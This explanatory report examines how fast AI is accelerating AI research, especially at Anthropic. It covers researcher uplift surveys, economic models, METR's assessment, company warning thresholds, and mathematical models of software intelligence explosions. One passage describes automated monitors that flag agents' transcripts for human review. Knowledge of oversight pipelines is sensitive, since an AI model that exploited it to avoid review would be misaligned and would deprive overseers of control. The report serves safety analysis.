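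AI can speed up a researcher's tasks by more than it raises the value of their output. In an invented example, a researcher does 40 hours of useful work a week without AI. With AI, they do 60 hours' worth of the same work in 30 hours and spend the other 10 hours making charts and dashboards. Those would have taken 60 hours by hand but are worth only 10 hours of useful work. The week's tasks would have taken 120 hours without AI, so the researcher works three times as fast. The week's output is worth 70 hours of useful work instead of 40, so it is 1.75 times as valuable.

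Value is the better guide to uplift, but people find it harder to judge. METR's staff, who know about the 2025 trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could see public work from only two of them, and was confident that both were exaggerating. The sample may also favour enthusiasts, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part. On one question, participants put their gain at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and expected 2.5 times by March 2027.

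Anthropic's staff reported a larger gain. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on its research teams, the median respondent estimated that they produced four times as much with the model Mythos Preview as without AI. The question asked about projects they would have worked on anyway, which should have excluded the dashboards. METR nonetheless suspects that people answering Anthropic's surveys think about how long their present tasks would take by hand, which would inflate their estimates, and Anthropic itself expected the true figure to be somewhat lower. METR (2026) had earlier reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that its staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of the small sample and the way Anthropic had framed the questions.

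### What eight times as much code implies

Kwa tried to calculate uplift without asking anyone how productive they felt. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic said this "almost certainly" overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa asked how much of a gain it would imply if the new code were as good as the old, using a standard equation from economics:

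research output = code^β × other work^(1−β)

β is the share of time researchers spent coding before AI. If code rises by a factor of M and other work stays the same, output rises by a factor of M^β. Kwa set β at one half, so an eightfold rise in code gives an uplift of the square root of 8, or about 2.83.

This equation assumes that code and other research work can make up for each other to a certain degree. Kwa therefore tried a more general version, in which the elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily extra code makes up for a shortage of other work. When σ is low, extra code is of little use without more of the other work, and when σ is high, the two are nearly interchangeable. Each row of the table fits the same eightfold rise in code.

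| σ | Speed of coding compared with before AI | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 |

The uplift hardly changes, because researchers adjust how they spend their time. In the top row, AI has made coding extremely fast, but more code is not very useful on its own, so researchers spend much less time coding and more on other work. In the bottom row, AI has sped up coding much less, but code can replace nearly all other work, so they code almost all day. Kwa could also rule out the extreme case where σ is zero. Instant coding would then let researchers spend all their time on other work instead of half. They would do twice as much other work and need only twice as much code, not eight times as much.

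The result depends much more on β, the share of their time that researchers used to spend coding. Kwa kept it at one half because that was roughly the middle of what people considered reasonable. If β were one third, the simple equation would give an uplift of exactly 2, and if it were one quarter, 1.7. But the calculation assumes that AI helps only with code. If AI also made other work 1.3 times as productive, the uplift with β at one half would rise from 2.83 to 3.22.

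Kwa has larger doubts about the code itself. AI may help more with low-stakes code than with high-stakes code, and adjusting for this lowers the uplift to between 2.33 and 2.66. AI may also use more lines to do the same job. In METR's 2025 trial, developers added an estimated 1.22 to 2.57 times as many lines to a task when they could use AI. Dividing by a middle value of 1.83 reduces Anthropic's eightfold rise to a 4.4-fold rise, and the uplift falls to between 1.84 and 2.08.

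Kwa doubts that wordiness explains much more than that. Code per person at Anthropic was already 2.5 times its old level in the last quarter of 2025, when AI was probably writing most of it. Over the next two quarters it rose to 5.8 times and then 8 times the old level, although the newer models did not seem much wordier than earlier ones.

Much of the new code may also work but have little value. Kwa has seen METR staff build a diagram of all the dependencies between a project's tasks, and redo a project's entire statistical method for a single check. A reader of Kwa's post made a similar point about product development, where easier coding lets people test more ideas but they find good ones about as often as before. The model accounts for code becoming less valuable as researchers produce more of it, but it assumes they divide their time sensibly. People may also write code with AI because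 it is fun.

Kwa's central estimate is an uplift of about 2.5 from coding agents alone, though others at METR disagree with its assumptions. The reasoning is clever, but it infers the value of code from the time researchers choose to spend on it, and Anthropic published the number of lines rather than the time. When lines take less human time to write, the number of lines is weaker evidence that anyone needed them.

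### From uplift to progress

Converting uplift into progress means allowing for the computers that experiments need. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt began by defining uplift more precisely. Imagine that everyone at a company could work several times faster at everything, including meetings and thinking, but had no help from AI. The uplift is the speed at which the company would be equally happy with either arrangement. Hiring the same multiple of extra people would be much less useful, since they would have to divide up the work and coordinate it. Greenblatt then combined uplift with computing power for experiments:

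speed of AI research = uplift^0.55 × computing power^0.45

Doubling uplift makes research go about 1.5 times as fast, or twice as fast if computing power also doubles. Greenblatt thinks about a third of all AI progress comes from training models on more computers. The rest comes from better methods, and only that part speeds up with uplift. The table applies these assumptions to several levels of uplift, with computing power fixed.

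| Uplift | Where the figure comes from | Better methods | All AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.55 | Greenblatt's guess for Mythos Preview | 1.3 times as fast | 1.2 times as fast |
| 2.5 | Kwa's estimate for coding agents | 1.7 times | 1.4 times |
| 3.5 | Needed to double the first rate | 2.0 times | 1.7 times |
| 4 | Anthropic staff's own estimate | 2.1 times | 1.8 times |
| 5.3 | Needed to double the second rate | 2.5 times | 2.0 times |

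The removal test for AI research covers better methods, because Kokotajlo and Lifland's progress multiplier excludes large increases in computing power. AI would therefore pass the test at an uplift of about 3.5. By Greenblatt's guess or Kwa's estimate, AI had not reached that threshold at Anthropic in the spring of 2026. If the staff's assessments of themselves were right, it had just reached it.

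Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, published in April, said that AI's contribution was "well short of" a lasting doubling of the company's overall progress, and that AI was speeding up engineering more than research judgement. Anthropic estimated that such a doubling would require an uplift "roughly an order of magnitude larger than what we observe". If the observed uplift was the fourfold gain from the staff poll, the required uplift is about 40. Greenblatt's equation gives 5.3, and Greenblatt believed that the AI Futures Project's model would give about 8. According to Greenblatt's equation, an uplift of 40 would make all AI progress more than five times as fast.

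Anthropic and Greenblatt disagree about how much progress extra research labour can produce with the same computers. Greenblatt considers exponents between 0.3 and 0.7 plausible for uplift. At 0.7, doubling all AI progress takes an uplift of 3.7, and at 0.3 it takes 21. An uplift of 40 would require an exponent of about 0.25, so Anthropic's figure implies that labour matters even less than in Greenblatt's most pessimistic case. The two could agree if Anthropic didn't believe the fourfold gain, since ten times Greenblatt's guess of 1.55 is about 16, which is between 3.7 and 21. Greenblatt offered a similar explanation, that the survey may mostly capture a general impression and Anthropic may have meant only that staff would be reporting a 40-fold gain by the time progress had doubled.

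Anthropic has not published the calculation behind its estimate, so outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right. The explanations have very different safety implications because Anthropic was using a doubling of progress as a warning threshold. If reaching it takes an uplift of 40, the company has plenty of time to prepare, but if it takes 5, staff who believe their uplift is already 4 should be worried.

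Progress can also become much faster without AI causing most of the change. Kwa calculated that if computing power grew eightfold over two years while uplift reached 3.5, AI research would go about five times as fast, but AI's own multiplier would be only 2. METR found in November that Anthropic was developing AI around twice as fast as a year earlier (Scripps News, *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, 2026), but AI may not have caused most of that speedup either.

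### Better measures

Several of these disputes come from having the wrong data. In March 2026 Chan and colleagues proposed 14 measures of how far companies have automated AI research, how fast AI is improving and whether people can still oversee the work. They recommend using the measures together because each has weaknesses that the others can make up for.

Records of how researchers spend their time would be among the most useful data. They would provide the β in Kwa's model directly and show which row of Kwa's table is closest to the truth. The rows give nearly the same uplift today but differ greatly on how high it could go. If researchers now spend 17% of their time coding, other work is limiting their progress, and in Kwa's model even instant coding could not raise the uplift above 4. If they spend 83% of their time coding, the model has no such ceiling. Chan and colleagues think companies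 would find these records somewhat harder to collect than most of the paper's other measures of automation, and suggest that outside groups could build the time-tracking software.

The capital share of research spending is the part spent on things like computers rather than on people. If a laboratory spends $4 billion on computers and $1 billion on staff, its capital share is 80%. The share should rise if the laboratory replaces researchers with AI agents, since it would pay for computers instead of salaries. But it also rises when the laboratory buys more chips for an ordinary training run. And if human judgement becomes the bottleneck, companies may bid up the pay of the few people who have it, which would keep the capital share down even if AI did nearly all the hours of work.

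A breakdown of how a company uses its computers would help to separate these cases, because it would list running agents and training models separately. Anthropic now publishes such figures, and according to *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026), the company describes computing power as one of the inputs to AI research that outsiders can most easily verify. The number of researchers a company employs is another useful check, which outsiders can already estimate from public sources. A company that keeps hiring experienced researchers at high salaries presumably still gets something from them that its agents can't supply.

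Companies could also measure human control by recording how often they use AI for high-stakes decisions and listing what their agents are allowed to do without asking. These records would show whether people are still making the choices, which counts of hours and lines leave out. Companies could also count the errors that reviewers missed in past work. At Anthropic, according to IT之家, automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of agents' work each week for further checks, and about 50 of those reach a human reviewer. Whether 50 is enough depends on how good the automated checks are, which can't be determined from the number of reviews alone.

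A randomized comparison of people and AI on the same research tasks is the measure closest to the side-by-side test. A company could give some tasks to people alone, some to AI alone and some to both together, which would give all three rates that the side-by-side and removal tests need. Chan and colleagues warn that such trials take significantly more effort than surveys or standard AI tests. The people working alone would also have to give up their agents during the trial, which METR's developers were already reluctant to do in 2025.

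## Measuring whether progress has sped up

A company that hasn't run such trials can still check whether its models are improving faster than they used to. The usual method is to plot models' scores by date, fit one straight line to the older models and another to the newer ones, and divide the second slope by the first. An index that used to rise 15 points a year and now rises 30 gives a speed-up of 2. An investigator can then try to work out how much of the speed-up came from AI and how much would have happened anyway because the company had more computers, more staff or better methods that people invented.

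### Dividing one slope by another

Uneven spacing on a capability index affects this division, although the index's arbitrary zero doesn't. If points near the top are easier to gain, a steady pace of progress will look like a speed-up.

For a measure that grows exponentially, such as the time horizon, speed should be compared in doublings per year. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of METR's January data, put growth at about threefold a year before 2024 and tenfold a year since. That is a rise from 1.6 to 3.3 doublings a year, or a speed-up of about 2.1 times. Dividing 10 by 3 would overstate the speed-up as more than 3 times. Epoch AI put the break in the time horizon's trend in October 2024 and found a speed-up of only 1.4 times.

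Combined figures for several companies can show growth speeding up even when no single company's growth has. Todd found in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, and growth in the total sped up largely because Anthropic became a bigger part of it. The same thing can happen on a chart of the best model at each date, when a company that was improving quickly all along overtakes one that was improving more slowly.

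### Where to put the break

The measured speed-up also depends on where the analyst ends the old trend line and starts the new one. Anthropic scores its models on the AECI, its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. For the period up to Mythos Preview, a model announced in April 2026, the AECI gives a speed-up of 1.86 if the new line starts at Opus 4.5 and 4.28 if it starts at Opus 4.6, which was released two and a half months later.

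An invented example shows why moving the break by one model can change the measured speed-up so much. Suppose an index has been rising 15 points a year. One model arrives on trend, and two months later another scores 8 points higher. A line through those two models rises 48 points a year, which is a speed-up of 3.2 times. If the new line starts one model earlier, it rises about 11 points over four and a half months, or 30 a year, and the speed-up falls to 2 times. The scores are the same in both cases, but the shorter line gives more weight to the last model's jump.

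The measured speed-up also depends on where the earlier trend line starts. In Epoch AI's published scores, OpenAI rose from 118.6 for GPT-3.5 in March 2022 to 128.3 for GPT-4o in May 2024, or 4.5 points a year. It then rose to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025, or 17.5 points a year, which is 3.9 times as fast. But if the earlier line starts with InstructGPT, which is dated seven weeks before GPT-3.5 and scores 104.6, the earlier pace is 10.4 points a year and the later pace is only 1.7 times as fast. Epoch AI's range for InstructGPT's score is wide, from 80 to 112. Joining two end points is cruder than fitting a line through every model, but a fitted line can also depend heavily on a few early scores.

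A single jump can also look like a lasting increase in the rate of progress. Suppose a company's index score rises 15 points a year until it trains one unusually large model, which scores 10 points above the trend. Later models keep that advantage but improve at the old rate. A line from just before the jump to a year afterwards rises 25 points, which looks like a 1.7-fold speed-up even though the pace was the same before and after the jump.

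*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the Mythos Preview jump, considered whether the faster pace might be temporary. Leaked information suggested that the model belonged to a new tier, larger than Opus. If Anthropic had used more computing power than the trend would predict, its later models might return to a slower pace. The analysis also said Anthropic might optimize more heavily for the tests in its own index, which would make its scores higher than independent ones. Investigators can only find out whether the faster pace will last by waiting for more models or getting access to unreleased ones.

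### The acceleration of 2024

The first well-documented acceleration in AI progress came before AI agents could do much research. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two, with a 90% acceleration in April 2024. This change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with a growing emphasis on reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for successful answers.

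The timing doesn't prove that reinforcement learning caused the speed-up, but the explanation is plausible because reinforcement learning works best on the kind of checkable task that dominates the index. If it is right, the pace of AI progress can nearly double because people found a better method, so a speed-up alone is weak evidence that AI is doing the designing.

*METR Time Horizons* used the same explanation to forecast that progress would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, because companies could raise spending on reinforcement learning very quickly only while it was a small part of their budgets.

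### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Anthropic's progress seems to have sped up. The best evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's team was at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and did as much work as two or three full-time employees. The team held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. Anthropic did not pay METR, but it provided free use of its models for the work.

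METR dated each model by the day it became available to most Anthropic employees, which let it include unreleased models on the same timeline as released ones (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself and worked from Anthropic's scores.

METR estimated that the AECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, Anthropic would make about as much progress in one year as it previously made in two. When METR made other reasonable choices in the analysis, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9.

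The figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reported two explanations that METR offered for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case part of the recent climb is only a correction. Or Anthropic may tune its models to the tests less than its competitors do, in which case including its competitors' scores would hide a real speed-up. The public figures don't show which explanation is more likely.

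Overall, METR judged that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, meaning those that a program or a language model can grade. It would not be surprised if the true speedup were near 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI is responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. Chan and Huamani (2026) added in their Associated Press report, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, that the METR team had some internal disagreements.

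Readers have to take much of this on trust. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR disclosed that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. The missing evidence includes METR's estimates of how fast Anthropic's methods are improving and its analysis of what might slow the company down. METR acknowledged that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were unsure how to interpret it.

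The redactions weaken the 80% figure more than the other main conclusion, that the AECI line bends. Anyone can check the bend on the chart, even if they disagree about its size. The 80% figure has almost no public support because it depends on evidence about how Anthropic trains its models. It is an informed guess by people who saw that evidence and had little reason to flatter the company, though METR noted that criticizing redactions could affect its future access.

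### A jump, a late arrival or AI

The AECI chart is at least some evidence against a single jump. Mowshowitz (2026) pointed out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, at Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. The internal models don't fit that pattern, and adding them raised the estimate from about 1.7, the figure in an earlier Anthropic system card, to about 1.9.

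A jump could still account for part of the change. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart under several assumptions. When dprkay allowed for both a jump at Mythos and a change in slope, the new slope was 1.63 times the old one. The ratio was 1.69 in another version, which assumed that an early Mythos Preview took ten weeks to affect research. A delay is sensible because researchers need time to learn to use a better model and to train the next one with its help. dprkay guessed that Anthropic's pace was about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and has reached 2 times only recently.

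| Estimate for Anthropic | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| METR, AECI | 1.9 (range 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR, with all developers' models | 1.4 |
| dprkay, with a jump at Mythos | 1.63 |
| dprkay, with a ten-week delay | 1.69 |
| METR, overall judgement | About 2 |

One objection accepts that the slope changed but disputes the reason. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist responded to METR by looking at each company separately, and argued that the acceleration of 2024 was an acceleration at OpenAI. OpenAI then led the field for a while, so its trend was almost the same as the frontier's. Anthropic had no such break until late 2025, when its slope also roughly doubled. If AI agents had doubled the pace on top of the earlier gain from reinforcement learning, a company that had both should now be moving four times as fast as the original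 trend. Instead, each company seems to have doubled its speed once. Nobody attributed OpenAI's break to AI agents, so nostalgebraist asked why Anthropic's couldn't be the same gain from reinforcement learning, arriving a year or so later.

Epoch AI's scores support the first part of this argument. Anthropic's score rose 11.5 points a year from Claude 2 in July 2023 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, and 12.9 points a year from then to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, which is hardly a break in the trend. The late-arrival explanation also fits METR's lower figure for all developers, since OpenAI's speed-up would already be part of the old trend.

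The timing is harder to explain. Epoch AI's list includes Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, set to think at length before answering. Anthropic was therefore selling a reasoning model eight months before METR's date for the break. Perhaps the training did not reach a large enough scale until late 2025. METR's position is similar, since it thinks factors other than AI probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025. Its claim about AI concerns the pace in October 2026.

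More data should help separate the two explanations. If Anthropic caught up on a method, its line should stay roughly straight at the new slope, as nostalgebraist says OpenAI's did. If better models are speeding up the research, the line should keep getting steeper as the models improve. dprkay's guess that the pace went from 1.5 to 2 during 2026 would favour the second explanation, but the measurement errors are large enough to produce that pattern by chance.

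### Computers and staff

An input can explain an acceleration only if it is growing faster than it used to. A company that triples its computing power every year may owe much of its progress to that growth, but if it was already tripling its computing power before progress sped up, the growth doesn't explain the change. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) treats this as one of the central results of METR's assessment, and it removes the most obvious alternative to AI as an explanation.

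Hiring is harder to dismiss. By dprkay's count, METR quoted eleven Anthropic researchers on the causes. One considered hiring the biggest factor, and another put it among the top two. A third preferred an explanation unrelated to AI, which Anthropic redacted. dprkay guessed that the number of researchers working on capabilities was growing 1.5- to twofold a year, but that would help explain a speedup only if the number had been growing more slowly before.

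### Applying the removal test

METR's two estimates allow a rough version of the removal test, which requires a progress multiplier above 2, though METR did not publish this calculation. If the old pace was 1 and the pace is now 2, AI supplies 80% of the gain, or 0.8, and everything else supplies the remaining 1.2. The progress multiplier is then 2 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.7, so AI has not crossed over. If the pace is now 3, the highest METR thought possible, AI supplies 1.6 and everything else 1.4. The multiplier is then 3 ÷ 1.4, or about 2.1, so AI has crossed over.

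The next table gives the multiplier for METR's low, central and high figures, with different shares of the gain due to AI.

| Pace compared with before | 60% due to AI | 80% due to AI | 100% due to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 3.0 |

If AI accounts for 80% of the gain, progress has to exceed about 2.7 times its earlier pace before AI outpaces human designers. If AI accounts for half the gain or less, no pace is high enough, because the contribution from other causes grows at least as fast as AI's.

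These figures cover all progress, including the part that comes from training on more computers, but the multiplier for AI research is supposed to cover only better methods. Ryan Greenblatt estimates that computers supply about a third of AI progress. If the old pace is 1 and the new pace is 2, better methods supplied 0.67 before and supply 1.67 now, assuming that computers still contribute 0.33. Without the 0.8 that AI contributes, methods would supply 0.87. The multiplier is therefore 1.67 ÷ 0.87, or about 1.9, just short of the crossover.

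A margin that small is less than the calculation's errors. The old pace already included some help from AI, since Anthropic launched its coding agent eight months before the period ended, and the subtraction doesn't remove that help. If AI supplied even a twentieth of the old pace, removing that too would bring the multiplier for methods to slightly more than 2, but the multiplier for all progress would still be only 1.7.

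Explaining why progress sped up is also different from estimating what would happen if AI were removed today. Anthropic's researchers have used up easy ideas faster than they would have on the old trend, so without AI they would now face harder problems. If that cut their pace on all progress from 1.2 to 0.95, the multiplier would be 2.1. But some of the gain credited to AI may come from methods that researchers now understand and could keep using without it. METR's percentage doesn't measure the size of either effect.

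Anthropic may therefore be on either side of the crossover by the removal test, but it appears to be well short of it by the side-by-side test. METR's understanding was that AI cannot yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training a model, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

### How much faster the researchers must be

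If overall progress has doubled while the contribution from computers has continued at an unchanged rate, people must be finding better methods more than twice as fast. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimated this increase using only the public version of METR's result. If computers supply a third of progress, methods have to arrive 2.5 times as fast to double the total (2.5 × ⅔ + ⅓ = 2). If computers supply half, the figure is three times. Cotra used a range of 2 to 3, partly because AI may not have caused the whole speed-up.

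In Cotra's simple model, where labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, the uplift is the square of the gain in methods, or between 4 and 9. Cotra raised the figure to about 10 because faster research uses up the easy improvements sooner, and researchers need more and more help to keep up the new pace. Staff at Anthropic informally report an uplift of about 12 from internal models.

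The agreement between 10 and 12 is weaker evidence than it looks, because Cotra described the 10 as very uncertain and people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. But the comparison is still relevant to the dispute about how much uplift a doubling requires. Greenblatt's equation gives 5.3, while Anthropic's statement in April implied as much as 40. If METR is right about the pace, and AI caused most of the change, an uplift of 40 is hard to believe, since even the staff's estimate is less than a third of that.

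### The companies' warning thresholds

Anthropic uses a factor of 2 in its safety rules, the Responsible Scaling Policy. According to Cotra's summary of the version that took effect in July 2026, Anthropic reaches the threshold for dramatically accelerated progress when it observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the research. AI's automation of research must also be a plausible cause of the change, as opposed to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

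This test of trends is easier to pass than the removal test. If progress doubles its pace and AI accounts for 80% of the gain, that just reaches Anthropic's threshold, though AI multiplies total progress by only 1.7. The policy requires only that AI be a plausible cause, so nobody has to estimate what people would now achieve without it.

Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 used the other comparison. Benzinga (2026) reported that Anthropic believed AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI. Anthropic had become less confident of this because its most concrete tests were saturating, meaning that models were scoring too close to the maximum for the tests to measure further improvement. Anthropic's estimate could have been correct even if the company had already met the policy's threshold.

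The private version of the report was more tentative. According to Brinsa, its central estimate was slightly below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also found a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". That criticism is fair, because the best available estimate has a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8, which is too wide to distinguish 1.97 from 2.03. A reader who sees "not yet" will assume that the company has measured a gap between the speed-up and 2.

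METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, and that the public report understated the acceleration overall. METR had made a related complaint about the February report, which it thought overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

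By November the disagreement had narrowed. In the filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra read METR's assessment alongside the policy and concluded that Anthropic had already met it.

OpenAI set a much higher bar for its most serious category. The April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework has two thresholds for AI self-improvement, "high" and "critical". A model reaches "high" if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches "critical" if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it makes a generation of improvement possible in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months.

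A company whose pace of progress had doubled would be at Anthropic's threshold and less than halfway to OpenAI's fivefold one. The advantage of OpenAI's fixed comparison with 2024 is that the baseline can't drift upwards as AI becomes an ordinary part of research. But requiring the fivefold pace to last for several months delays the warning. At that pace, three months would bring as much progress as fifteen months at the 2024 pace.

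## What the curve does after AI takes the larger part

Anthropic may be close to the crossover by the removal test, but passing it would not determine how the curve behaves afterward. Growth can stay steady after AI takes over most of the design work, and it can also accelerate toward infinity while people do all of it. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives an example of such acceleration from the economist Michael Kremer, who found in 1993 that growth rates over the last million years had been roughly proportional to population. His equations describe hyperbolic growth, which reaches infinity on a fixed date, and they do not involve AI. Actual growth stopped following that curve when population growth slowed.

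The two events are separate. Suppose a company employs 1,000 researchers and has enough computers to run 100 AI researchers who are just as good. Doubling the software's efficiency lets the same computers run twice as many, so AI overtakes the people when efficiency has risen tenfold. Whether improvements are getting easier or harder to find affects when that happens and the shape of the curve afterwards, but not the tenfold rise required.

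### The standard equation

Most recent models of automated AI research start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

rate of progress = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is the efficiency of AI software, L is the amount of research labour and δ is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much adding researchers at the same time speeds up progress. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress, and if it is lower, they partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If β is above zero and the number of researchers is fixed, the yearly percentage gain in efficiency shrinks. In Jones's account, technology has kept growing exponentially because the number of people has too.

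Once AI does all the research, labour no longer depends on population. It equals computing power, C, multiplied by efficiency, A. Putting C × A in place of L gives:

rate of progress = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

If computing power is fixed and the exponent on A is exactly 1, efficiency grows by the same percentage every year. If the exponent is higher, the percentage rises and the curve reaches infinity on a fixed date. If it is lower, the percentage falls. The exponent is above 1 whenever λ is greater than β, so researchers usually report the ratio of the two, which they call the returns to research effort:

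r = λ ÷ β

Ord also uses r, but for the whole exponent, 1 + λ − β. If λ is 0.9 and β is 0.6, r is 1.5 in the usual sense and 1.3 in Ord's. Both are above 1 in the same cases, so either can be used to tell whether progress accelerates, but their values are not interchangeable.

MacAskill and Moorhouse's equation for technology as a whole has the same form, with λ at 0.75 and β at 2.4, which makes r about 0.3. A feedback loop through all of technology would therefore fade even if machines did all the research. The argument for an explosion depends on AI software being much easier to keep improving than technology in general.

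### One loop that fades and one that accelerates

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, illustrate both outcomes with an imaginary laboratory whose computers never change. It begins with one AI researcher that writes one paper a month. The first two papers double the software's efficiency, so after two months the laboratory can run two AI researchers. The outcome then depends on how many papers each further doubling takes. The table extends their two cases to a fourth doubling.

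| Doubling | AI researchers | Fading: papers needed | Fading: months | Accelerating: papers needed | Accelerating: months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 8 | 54 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 0.8 |

Ideas get harder to find in both cases. In the fading case, the number of papers needed triples each time while the number of researchers only doubles, so each doubling takes 50% longer than the last, and r is about 0.6. In the accelerating case, the number of papers needed rises by only half each time, so each doubling takes three quarters as long as the last, and r is about 1.7. The times in the accelerating column add up to eight months, at which point efficiency would become infinite.

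A fading loop can still be very fast at first. In another of Eth and Davidson's examples, r is 0.9 and the first doubling takes three days. Software doubles about 30 times in the first year, which is five years' worth of progress at the pace they estimated for early 2025. The second year brings about a year and a half's worth, and the third about one year's. An observer might well call the first year an explosion, even though each doubling was already taking longer than the last.

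An r of exactly 1 seems unlikely to occur by chance, but Eth and Davidson suggest that people might hold progress near it. During the COVID-19 pandemic, many countries kept the number of new infections per case close to 1 for long periods, because governments tightened restrictions when cases rose and relaxed them when cases fell. People might respond to AI progress in the same way.

### Why infinity needs ever-shorter turns

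The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published an early model of this kind in 1985. Suppose computers double in speed every two years, and AI takes over the research that makes this happen. After the first doubling, the AI researchers think twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year, the third takes half a year, and so on. The doubling times add up to four years, at which point computers would be infinitely fast.

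To get there, the turns have to become shorter than a day, then a second, and eventually any length of time. But a turn might always take at least three months, for example, if a factory needs that long to make a new chip.

| Doubling | No floor: months taken | No floor: finished in month | Three-month floor: months taken | Three-month floor: finished in month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 24 | 24 | 24 |
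| 2 | 12 | 36 | 12 | 36 |
| 3 | 6 | 42 | 6 | 42 |
| 4 | 3 | 45 | 3 | 45 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 46.5 | 3 | 48 |
| 6 | 0.75 | 47.25 | 3 | 51 |
| 7 | 0.38 | 47.63 | 3 | 54 |

With the floor, computers double in speed five times by month 48, rather than infinitely many times, and are 32 times as fast as at the start. Their speed then keeps doubling every three months, a 16-fold increase each year, and ten years after the start they are more than 500 million times as fast. This growth is exponential, so their speed stays finite at every date.

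The curve can reach infinity even if each turn takes more than half as long as the one before. The roboticist Hans Moravec worked out how quickly the turns must shrink. Suppose the first generation of machines takes a year to design its successor. If the tenth generation is ten times as fast, the hundredth a hundred times as fast, and so on, the first 100 generations take about 5.2 years and the first 1,000 take about 7.5. The total grows without limit, so the curve never reaches infinity. But if the tenth generation is 100 times as fast and the hundredth 10,000 times, all the generations together take less than 1.65 years. The dividing line is only slightly above the first case. For the curve to reach infinity, the speed of generation n has to grow a little faster than n × log n × log log n, with the series of logarithms continuing for as long as they make sense.

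Ord turns this into a general theorem. Call the length of turn number n Tₙ, and the gain in capability from that turn ΔAₙ. Capability reaches infinity in finite time if and only if both of these are true:

T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … adds up to a finite total

ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … grows without limit

To reach infinite capability in a finite time, the loop must complete infinitely many turns in that time, and the total gain from those turns must grow without limit. Meeting one condition doesn't make up for failing the other. Suppose capability starts at 3, and each turn multiplies it by 2 raised to the power of its current value. Capability reaches 24 after one turn and about 400 million after two. If turn n takes 1/n of a year, the loop still never reaches infinity. A loop that adds only 1/n of a point each turn does reach it if turn n takes 1/n^1.01 of a year.

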